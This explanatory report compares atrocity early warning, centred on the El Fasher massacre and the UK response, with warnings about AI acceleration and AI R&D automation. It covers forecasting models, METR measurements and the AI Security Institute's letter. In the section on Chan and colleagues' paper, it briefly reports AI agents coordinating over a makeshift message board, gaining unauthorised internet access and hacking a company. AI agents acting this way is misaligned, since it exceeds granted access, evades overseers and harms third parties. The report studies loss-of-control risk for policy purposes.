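# Atrocity early warning as a model for warnings about AI acceleration: where the comparison fails

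## What atrocity early warning is, and what an AI acceleration warning warns of

Atrocity early warning is the practice of forecasting large-scale violence against civilians and telling governments, international organisations and the people in danger while there is still time to act. It is based on the observation that the Holocaust and other genocides were never spontaneous and that warning signs came before the killing. Over about three decades, researchers, governments and regional bodies have built forecasting models, monitoring networks and reporting channels to catch those signs. Getting decision-makers to act on the warnings has proved harder, and they have a long record of disregarding them.

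Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now use their own systems to do much of the work of building the next ones, and a group of prominent researchers has warned governments that this could make AI advance faster than societies can respond. How much people worried about this danger can learn from the record of atrocity early warning depends on how similar the two kinds of warning are.

### Atrocity early warning

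In either field, an early warning is a claim made to someone who can act that a specified harm is likely within a stated time unless something is done. Mass killing is the most sharply defined harm in atrocity work. The Early Warning Project, a public forecasting system that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College launched in 2015, defines it as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 noncombatants in one country within 12 months, where the victims are targeted as members of a group.

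In long-range risk assessment, analysts use a statistical model to compare many countries and identify where mass killing is most likely to begin. The Early Warning Project forecasts up to two years ahead, and some others forecast up to five or even ten. Some projects add crowd forecasts, or the judgement of people who know the country. Much of the statistical work happens in capitals far from the places at risk, as Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues acknowledge in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (2022), a collection of essays from a Holocaust Museum seminar. A foreign ministry can use these assessments to decide where to send diplomats and money, but they aren't detailed enough to show which town to evacuate.

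Short-range warning tracks particular places month to month or hour to hour. In 2022 the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, a project at Uppsala University, was forecasting whether at least 25 people would die in political violence in a given country in a given month. Data projects such as ACLED, which logs individual violent events, publish updates often enough to keep such forecasts current. Regional organisations, particularly in Africa, also run warning mechanisms. Some warnings involve no model. People in danger send text messages, and journalists and aid workers report what they see. Chiara De Franco, who studied seven escalating conflicts, notes in the collection by Zapata and colleagues that journalists and NGO staff may have stronger reasons than officials to raise the alarm early in a crisis, because they worry less about their reputations.

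Even here, forecasters have to choose what to forecast. Håvard Hegre, a conflict researcher at Uppsala, points out in the same collection that a threshold of 1,000 deaths a year included the fighting in Tigray and northern Nigeria in 2020 but excluded Mali and Burkina Faso, and asks whether these conflicts differ in kind. He would rather forecast the number of deaths each month. Still, the disagreement is about where to draw lines on a scale that everyone accepts, since deaths can be counted.

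The forecasts have not reliably led to action. Specialists use the term "warning-response gap" for the recurring pattern in which the right people receive a warning but no timely preventive action follows, as happened before the massacre in the Sudanese city of El Fasher in October 2025. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, gives the usual explanations, which are that decision-makers want more certainty than a forecast can give, they are busy with existing crises, mandates are vague, and nobody has agreed in advance what should trigger a response. A lack of political will underlies these problems, and better forecasting may do little to change that.

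### Warnings about AI acceleration

The idea behind the AI warning dates from the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build an even better machine, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

AI acceleration is any marked rise in the speed at which AI capabilities improve. Its most discussed cause is AI R&D automation, in which AI systems carry out the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better successors with little or no human direction. In this report, an intelligence explosion is a feedback loop of AI R&D automation that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. A company can automate much of its research without causing one. Some writers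 use the term more loosely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), for example, includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

The fullest recent statement of the warning is a September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research. Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. Some of the people giving this warning therefore hold senior posts at the companies it concerns.

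Their case begins with what is already happening inside those companies. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single-digit percentages in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Code is only part of research, so a more informative figure is the share of R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic reported this second figure itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how well people oversee AI agents and how computing power is used.

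OpenAI's research staff now get 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every working day of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company believes it has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. However, OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than the amount of agent effort. People still set the research priorities, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

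Chan and colleagues describe the feared feedback loop: AI systems that get better and faster at research act as additional researchers, and this larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write). A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours on an AI research task. If expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

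More researchers need not mean faster progress, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The paper captures this contest in a small model. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ measures how much output rises with extra labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, labour E grows in proportion to software quality A, so E = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement brings the next one sooner. With r defined as λ/β, growth accelerates when r > 1.

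Historical data on three subfields of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress is ten times faster than today, so work that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

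This calculation explains why serious people are worried, but it is a weak basis for a forecast. In two of the three subfields, the 90% range for r extends well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, and at those values progress would slow down. The data come from years when computing power was growing fast, which may have inflated the estimates, although leaving out some kinds of software improvement would have lowered them. The model also omits several obstacles that the authors discuss separately. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, training data may run short, and a single training run can last three months or more. The most serious obstacle may be limited computing power. It is unclear whether useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion.

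Outside measurement shows acceleration, but so far nothing like an intelligence explosion, which would fit several years of progress into six months or less. The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

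Experts disagree about where this is heading. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes some observers who see the beginnings of Good's feedback loop and others who see tools about as remarkable as the spreadsheet. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers are divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. The spreadsheet comparison has become harder to defend now that AI completes a quarter of one leading company's R&D with little supervision, but whether a full explosion is possible remains an open question.

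Chan and colleagues worry first that AI acceleration would bring dangerous capabilities before the defences against them. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. They also fear that humans would lose oversight of the research and then control of the systems it produces. They cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 as an early sign. Roughly 1,200 of its agents, which were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Finally, they fear that a state or company might turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might strike first. They concede that AI could also speed up safety research, and that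 systems superhuman only in narrow fields would leave society more time.

They make three groups of recommendations to policymakers:

- Obtain visibility into the automation of AI R&D. Companies would report standard indicators, such as the fraction of research that AI contributes, and independent auditors might work inside them, much as government inspectors do at nuclear plants.
- Develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. The options include safety conditions for further development, limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, the means to pause particular workloads in data centres, and tools for verifying international agreements.
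- Prepare to adapt, with emergency plans, quicker government decision-making and legal safeguards on the state's own use of AI.

The paper falls a little short of the definition of an early warning given above. It names harms, recipients and things to do. It also gives a rough date for automation (most AI R&D within a few years), based partly on the rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. But it gives neither a date nor a probability for the explosion, and the authors admit in a note that they have no precise way to define one, so there is no equivalent of the body count. The paper is closest to a long-range risk assessment, while METR's work inside Anthropic is closer to short-range warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's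 own "early warning threshold", but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### When a lesson carries over

No published work appears to compare these two kinds of warning in full, but the philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a way to do so. Her *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) distinguished the features that two things share (the positive analogy), those in which they differ (the negative analogy), and those not yet known to be either (the neutral analogy). Hesse's example was billiard balls as a model for gas molecules. Both move and collide, but only the balls have colours. The neutral features make the model useful because they suggest what to investigate next.

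Paul Bartha argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy that a good analogy needs a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the conclusion, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case. A difference that breaks the connection ruins the argument, and other differences can be ignored. Counting similarities is therefore not enough to judge an analogy. A lesson from atrocity early warning carries over to warnings about AI acceleration only if the mechanism that made it true there is also present for AI acceleration.

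The lesson of the text messages from people in danger is that those on the spot should have a direct channel for warnings. This works because they see preparations for violence before anyone in a capital does, and they have every motive to report them, since they may be the ones who die. In AI, the people on the spot are the companies' staff. They also see things first, because companies use new systems internally before releasing them; this is positive analogy. Their motive is different, because an AI researcher is in no more danger than anyone else and draws a salary from the company that the warning would be about; this is negative analogy. Whether enough staff would speak up if the law protected them is neutral, and worth finding out. A channel for them makes sense, but it would be a mistake to assume that they will use it as readily as people in a threatened village do.

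Five differences between the fields could break a mechanism in this way:

- Forecasters of mass killing can learn from a record of past cases. No intelligence explosion has ever happened.
- Governments and armed groups commit atrocities. Private companies develop advanced AI, and they also hold most of the evidence about how fast it is moving.
- An atrocity warning can point to particular people who are about to die. A warning about AI acceleration has no visible victims to point to.
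- A mass killing takes place somewhere, usually within one country. A few companies could set off an intelligence explosion that affects everyone.
- Political violence can escalate quickly, but it does not ordinarily make the next escalation faster by a predictable factor. An intelligence explosion would gather speed as it went, and could outrun normal policymaking altogether.

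## Two warnings to the British government: El Fasher and self-improving AI

The British government has recently received warnings about both atrocities and AI acceleration. Starting in July 2023, researchers at Yale University repeatedly warned it that a paramilitary force was likely to massacre civilians in the Sudanese city of El Fasher, and in October 2025 the force did. In November 2026 the government's own AI Security Institute told the prime minister that AI might advance faster than people could control it. The first warning was far more specific, but the second got a quicker public response from a more senior person.

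### The warnings about El Fasher

In April 2023 war broke out between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the militias behind the Darfur genocide of the early 2000s. Britain had more influence than most countries over the international response because it is the "penholder" on Sudan at the UN Security Council, which means its diplomats lead the drafting of resolutions.

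The fullest account of the warnings is Nathaniel Raymond's *Written Testimony* (2026) to a House of Commons committee. Raymond runs the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale's School of Public Health, which uses satellite images and publicly available information to detect threats to civilians. He was the main person giving the warnings and now severely criticizes the people he warned, so the testimony is one side's account. He says he checked it against messages, meeting notes and phone records. He also answered MPs' questions on the day the testimony was published, and the transcript is the International Development Committee's *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention* (2026).

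In the spring and summer of 2023 the lab documented RSF fighters systematically killing Masalit people in West Darfur. Its analysts traced the path of the arson attacks and concluded that the RSF meant to encircle El Fasher. As many as 1.5 million people, mainly from the Fur and Zaghawa ethnic groups, had taken refuge in the city and the camps around it. By July the analysts judged a full-scale attack likely. They expected that the army would not stop it and that ethnic mass killing would follow. They also concluded that the attack could not begin until the rains ended, about four months later, because RSF pickup trucks could not use the roads before then.

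The lab first warned the US government, which was then funding its work on Sudan. That same month Raymond spoke at a private Security Council briefing, where British diplomats asked him what could prevent a massacre. He proposed sending the rapid reaction brigade of the UN peacekeeping mission in neighbouring South Sudan, under a new Council mandate. Those troops were already in the region, and the UN would have needed time to recruit others. He told the diplomats that the force would need aircraft, field hospitals and an agreement with the Sudanese government, and admitted that the Council was unlikely to approve it. In later briefings he also proposed an exclusion zone patrolled from the air. The force was never sent.

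By November 2023 the lab considered an assault imminent. In January 2024 it turned down further US government money so that it could warn independently, and private donors paid for the work instead. In its first independent public report, in April 2024, the lab identified arson attacks on nine villages west of El Fasher and concluded that a siege had begun. The siege lasted more than 18 months, during which the lab published nearly 70 reports, about one every nine days. Raymond says that from July 2023 it also gave the Foreign Office over two dozen private briefings. Attendees included diplomats at the UN, the Sudan team, the atrocity prevention team and senior staff of David Lammy, who became foreign secretary in July 2024.

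The requests changed as the siege went on. Raymond told the International Development Committee that ministers should have said publicly that genocidal killing was imminent, and then confronted the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which he calls the RSF's main military backer. The UAE denies arming the group. In May 2024 he showed officials location data from RSF phones. One phone had travelled from Addis Ababa to Abu Dhabi in four hours, when no commercial flight linked the two cities. The officials asked whether the lab would publish the data. According to Raymond, the UAE was putting pressure on Britain, and the officials wanted somebody else to produce the evidence. The lab kept the phone data secret because it needed the data to predict attacks, and published evidence about weapons instead.

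In June 2024 British diplomats secured Security Council resolution 2736, which demanded that the RSF end the siege, and it seems to have paused the RSF's assault for a while. Raymond says that satellite images showed RSF vehicles stopping, and that a confidential source reported an order from the UAE to hold the assault. Tens of thousands of people, and possibly more than 100,000, escaped during the pause. Raymond believes the attack resumed once the RSF and the UAE saw that nobody would enforce the resolution. His explanation is uncertain because outsiders cannot check the confidential source. Still, the pause is the best evidence in this case that diplomatic pressure could save lives.

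Also in 2024, according to Raymond, the Foreign Office told the lab to warn only once that the city was falling, and only when it was sure. Officials had some reason to worry about false alarms, because the lab had called an assault imminent in November 2023 and the city held out for almost two more years. Kate Ferguson, co-director of the charity Protection Approaches, told the same hearing that the instruction misunderstands how genocide happens. In her view, prevention largely means buying time for more people to get away. If so, successful prevention will often make the warner look wrong. The pause of June 2024, for example, let people escape but also delayed the event that would have proved the lab right.

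On 26 September 2025 the lab told a British diplomat at the UN that El Fasher was about to fall. It also drafted a cable for the diplomat to send to London, calling for contingency plans in case of genocidal killing. Raymond does not know whether the diplomat sent it, but believes so. The city fell a month later.

There are two very different estimates of the number of dead:

- The UN human rights office concluded that the RSF killed at least 6,000 people in the first six days, according to Raymond.
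- The Yale lab estimates that the RSF may have murdered as many as 60,000 people in October and November. It bases this on sources in Sudan, UN figures, reports by Sudanese journalists and satellite images of more than 150 piles that look like groups of bodies.

The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, because the UN's is a minimum covering less than a week. The Yale figure depends more on inference, and it emerged early. In *2025 Speech on Gaza and Sudan*, Sarah Champion, who chairs the International Development Committee, told the Commons that an academic had given MPs 60,000 as a "low estimate" about three weeks after the city fell. The RSF spent months burning and burying bodies, which will probably make a full count impossible. Either figure is many times the 1,000-death threshold for a mass killing. *UN mission to Sudan*, published by Dabanga, reports that a UN fact-finding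 mission identified "hallmarks of genocide" against the Zaghawa and Fur in February 2026. The lab had named the same two groups in 2023.

### The government's side

Baroness Chapman, the minister for development and Africa, gave evidence to the International Development Committee straight after Raymond and had not yet read his testimony. She did not accept that Britain had put its relationship with the UAE ahead of preventing genocide, and she doubted that publicly naming the UAE would have helped. She said that about a dozen countries were interfering in Sudan and that Britain needed to keep enough influence to bring them into talks. A government that publicly shames such countries may lose that influence. She offered to look at Raymond's evidence and to correct the record if she was wrong. As of early December 2026, it appears that the government has not published a detailed reply to the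 testimony and the committee has not published a report on it.

Witnesses and reporters have offered other explanations for the weak response. Ferguson agreed with much of Raymond's account but put more weight on the Foreign Office. It had no strategy for atrocity prevention and no rule about how much evidence should lead to action, and its Sudan team resisted the whole idea. She also described how the 2024 general election interrupted the work of Andrew Mitchell, then a Foreign Office minister. He had asked her and a colleague for a list of people he should call. The government announced the election just as they sent it, and campaign rules stopped him from continuing steps he had already begun.

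Budget cuts may also have influenced the government's response. The Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), which scrutinises British aid, found that officials had drawn up several options for protecting civilians in Sudan and that the government had chosen the least ambitious. Arab News, in *UK rejected plans to help stop atrocities in Sudan, says report* (2025), cited *The Guardian*'s account that there were four options and that the government made its choice because of cuts to the aid budget. Ferguson disagrees that the budget was the reason and blames culture and the lack of a strategy.

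Chapman said she did not think ministers had ever turned down the most ambitious option on Sudan. But she had been Africa minister only since September 2025, and Ferguson dates the options paper to about a year earlier. Chapman also asked whether anyone had put those options to ministers at all. If officials chose the weakest option themselves, ICAI's finding and Chapman's recollection could both be right. In that case, the warning would have reached the Foreign Office without ministers having to make a decision about it.

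Raymond's claim about the UAE is the most serious of these explanations and the hardest to verify. He conceded that officials had told him the pressure was significant but not what it was, and he wants a parliamentary inquiry to examine the government's papers. The lack of a set procedure is better established. Chapman said she was "very sympathetic" to Raymond's argument for protocols, and told MPs that some of what her department does feels ineffective on the ground.

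The government acted before the city fell. In its July 2026 progress report, included in ICAI's *Initial government update on UK aid to Sudan review* (2026), it counts eight Security Council resolutions on Sudan since the war began and notes that Russia vetoed another, on protecting civilians, which every other member had supported. In early October 2025, as conditions in North Darfur worsened, the government brought forward £10 million for humanitarian work, which could feed and shelter people but not stop the RSF.

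Much of the diplomatic effort came after El Fasher fell. Britain called a Security Council session on 30 October 2025, and in February 2026 it launched a Coalition for Atrocity Prevention and Justice in Sudan. Ferguson said she and others had been calling for such a coalition before the city fell.

The next test was El Obeid, another Sudanese city under siege. Will Hines, the Foreign Office's humanitarian director, told MPs in June that early warning there had already led to specific instructions to embassies, and called this "clearly a better model". Kirsty McNeill, answering for the Foreign Office in UK Parliament's *Sudan* (2026), said that by November Britain had called for an urgent debate at the UN Human Rights Council, which led to an inquiry, and had joined public statements and supported local aid workers. Britain reacted faster than it had to El Fasher, but still mostly with diplomacy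 and investigation.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

The AI Security Institute, a government research body set up in November 2023, tests advanced AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They also point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the companies' goodwill.

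The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, is dated 29 November. Burnham had the institute publish it the next day. He also read its main conclusion aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

The directors believed that, if development continues on its current course, AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained "highly uncertain" about this. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes more of the letter. Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors thought this had brought recursive self-improvement without human involvement much closer in recent months. They also saw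 no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

The AI Security Institute set out its reasoning the same day in its *Technical primer*. Like Chan and colleagues, it worries that dangerous capabilities could arrive before the defences against them. It adds that progress could also outpace efforts to measure capabilities and assess their risks, but accepts that progress could slow down.

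The quoted passages of the letter are vague compared with the El Fasher warnings. In July 2023 the Yale lab could name the attackers, the likely victims, the place and the earliest season for an attack. The passages give no date or probability. They describe something as possible without calling it likely, and they contain no request for any particular measure.

Burnham had been warned before the letter. In September 2026 MPs asked him about Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who put the chance that AI could threaten human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* listed gaps in British law. Among other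 things, Britain lacked statutory powers to get access to models, controls on training and on companies' internal use of AI, and a power to stop dangerous development.

### What Burnham announced

Burnham responded in public on 30 November, the day after the date on the letter. The Prime Minister's Office set out his plans in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Britain would also use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues would need the US and China on board. The compact would rest on four guardrails:

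- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are goals, and the announcement included no means of enforcing them on AI developers. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models. He did not announce a legal right of access or a power to halt development, so the most important gaps the Commons committee had identified twelve days earlier remained open. The institute was to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders'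 summit in November 2027, but most of what he proposed for AI developers depends on agreement there.

Other measures in the announcement were not a response to the letter. The Budget had already provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A cybersecurity bill would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill could limit the damage from AI-assisted hacking but would do little about AI companies automating their own research.

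Even the one-day interval is slightly misleading. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and had been talking to the institute over the same few days. The letter was therefore part of a conversation he was already having, and it gave him a document to cite in public.

### Why the AI warning got a faster hearing

The Yale lab initially got attention just as quickly as the institute. At the first briefing, in July 2023, British diplomats asked Raymond what they should do. But over the next two years his warnings went mostly to officials and advisers, while the institute's letter went straight to the prime minister, who wanted it made public. The institute is part of the government, whereas Yale's lab is a foreign university group. Ferguson told the International Development Committee that even the Foreign Office's own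 atrocity specialists were too junior and too easy to sidestep.

Protecting El Fasher would have meant confronting a close partner or sending troops into a war, whereas setting up a Cabinet committee and promising to raise AI at the G20 is easy for a prime minister. This difference may also explain why the government seemed to require more certainty about El Fasher than about AI. The Foreign Office wanted the lab to be sure before saying that the city was falling, but Burnham was willing to quote a judgement that its authors called highly uncertain. If the difficulty of acting is the reason, he or his successors will probably demand much stronger evidence before forcing a company to stop a training run.

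A few days before the letter, a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, and that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times. The attack was not an example of AI acceleration, but it made AI an urgent subject for a British prime minister. By contrast, Raymond told MPs that there was no public pressure to act on El Fasher. Twenty years earlier, students, celebrities and faith leaders had demonstrated for a peacekeeping force in Darfur.

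Two cases cannot show which of these reasons mattered most, because access, cost and public pressure all favoured the AI warning, and the ministers were different too. El Fasher is also a biased example of how the government handles atrocity warnings, since the hearing took place because the city fell. Successful prevention leaves much less evidence. Chapman told the International Development Committee that at the start of 2026 a conflict on Ethiopia's border with Eritrea and in Tigray had looked imminent. She had raised it at every meeting with Ethiopian ministers, and by June it looked less likely, but she could not say that Britain had prevented it. Likewise, if no intelligence explosion happens, it will be hard to know whether Burnham's measures helped or whether the danger was never as great as the institute feared.

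The announcements are only a few days old, so there is no outcome to judge yet. By June 2024, British diplomats had gone further on El Fasher, obtaining a Security Council resolution that applied to a named armed group and a named city. The attackers seem to have stopped for a time, but the city fell sixteen months later because nobody with the power to enforce the resolution did so.

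## Estimating the danger: a record of past cases against an event without precedent

To decide how much to spend on preventing a harm, a government needs some idea of how likely the harm is. Researchers assessing a country's risk of mass killing can look up how often countries in a similar condition went on to have one. No intelligence explosion has happened, so people who forecast AI acceleration extend trends, build models of the research process and use their own judgement. In 2026, their forecast dates differed by about twenty years.

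### How the Early Warning Project ranks countries

The Early Warning Project looks for the countries that most resemble those where mass killing broke out in the past, as they were a year or two beforehand. Its method, which the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) explains, has four steps:

1. The researchers collect more than 30 variables for every internationally recognised independent country with over 500,000 people. They use only public data that cover nearly all countries, go back at least to 1960 and carry little risk of hindsight bias.
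2. They record when each new mass killing since 1960 began.
3. A statistical program works out how much weight each variable deserves as a predictor. It penalises heavy weights and can set weak ones to zero, so that the model is less likely to mistake past coincidences for patterns.
4. The researchers enter each country's latest figures, and the model gives a probability that a new mass killing will begin there within a two-year period. They then rank the countries by probability.

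The model is a logistic regression. If x₁, x₂ and so on are a country's values for the variables, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the weights, the probability is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The variables include infant mortality, population, coup attempts in the past five years, battle deaths, freedom of religion, bans on political parties and economic growth, as the project's handout *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* shows. Chad ranked first in 2024–25 mainly because of its 2021 coup, its leaders' frequent approval of political killings, its history of mass killing and its high infant mortality.

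These predictors are not necessarily causes. Countries that have not accepted a UN protocol on civil and political rights are more likely to have a mass killing, but persuading a government to accept it would not necessarily protect anyone. The project also leaves out some factors that might improve its predictions, such as dangerous speech, because nobody has collected suitable data on them.

To measure accuracy, the researchers fit the model to one period and compared its estimates with what happened in later years. In any given year, about two out of three countries that later had a new mass killing were among the 30 ranked highest, which the project treats as high risk. Picking 30 of the 168 countries at random would catch fewer than one in five of them. A country in the top 30 is therefore about nine times as likely to have a new mass killing as one outside it.

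The ranking is fairly stable at the top. Of the 30 countries on the 2024–25 list, 26 were still there a year later. Lower ranks can change sharply without good reason. South Sudan rose from 86th to 18th in the 2024–25 assessment, although its data had barely changed, because the researchers had made small adjustments to the model. The next year it dropped out of the top 30 again.

### What a 7.5% risk means

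In December 2025 the project estimated a 7.5% chance of a new mass killing in India by the end of 2026, the fourth-highest risk in the world. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reported that India ranked highest among countries where no mass killing was under way.

The 7.5% covers both 2025 and 2026. The project based it on 2024 data and released its summary handout on 15 December 2025, nearly halfway through that period. If the risk was spread evenly and no new mass killing had begun by then, the risk for the remaining time was about 4%. A reader who took 7.5% as the risk for the next twelve months would have put it at nearly twice that level.

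If the estimate is right, three out of 40 countries with India's score would have a new mass killing within the two years, and 37 would not. So if India has no new mass killing in that time, that is not evidence that the forecast was wrong.

The project's published averages are not quite consistent, which gives some idea of how far to trust a figure like 7.5%. A new mass killing begins in about 1.4% of countries in an average year, or roughly 2.8% over two years, which is four or five countries. The average two-year estimate in the 2024–25 assessment was 1.6%, which is fewer than three. Mass killings may have started less often in recent years than over the whole period, or the estimates may be too low. If they are all too low by the same proportion, India's risk was nearer 13%.

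The same arithmetic works for the whole list. The project says that one or two countries have a new mass killing each year, so two to five is a reasonable expectation over two years. If two-thirds of those countries are in the top 30, one to three countries on the list will have a new mass killing, and the other 27 to 29 high-risk countries will not. One or two countries that the project did not flag will also have a new mass killing.

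### Extending the trend in AI capabilities

The best-known AI trend comes from METR, which has skilled people attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts its success rate at 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI system can work unsupervised.

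By May 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. It added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which presented that update, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and that public models had reached as much as 27 hours. If that growth continues, models will succeed half the time on tasks of nearly seven working weeks by November 2027, and on tasks longer than a working year by November 2028.

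The doubling time seems reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger called ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. But when a quantity doubles every 3.6 months, an error of that size moves a forecast date by only about four months.

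Applying the trend to actual research is much harder. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions, and a computer can check the results of most of them. Its November update included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a new research direction also requires judgement, and it can take months to find out whether the choice was good.

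Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) tries to measure this gap. Naam compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data indicated and 41 times as long as Google's. If the horizon on real work is 33 times shorter but grows at the same rate, it lags by five doublings, or about 18 months. Naam also found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolated, and a slower rate would mean a far longer lag. But four months is a short period, some of the tasks staff give to AI may be impossible, and Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, may be well ahead.

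Even a reliable trend would only let us predict when AI will be able to do tasks of a given length, and nobody knows what task length, if any, would let AI take over AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, once relied on time horizons to predict when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead call this a huge weakness of the method and say it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the engineers' work.

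### Explaining the speed-up at Anthropic

Much of the argument in November 2026 was about METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders had to work out for themselves what the estimate implied.

Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) works backwards from the doubling to how much faster the researchers must be working. A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training and on the quality of the algorithms. Training compute was not growing any faster than before, so the algorithms had to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

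speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays on trend, tripling the speed of research takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the multiple may now be about ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls. Cotra warns that these estimates are very uncertain, but a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts, within a year.

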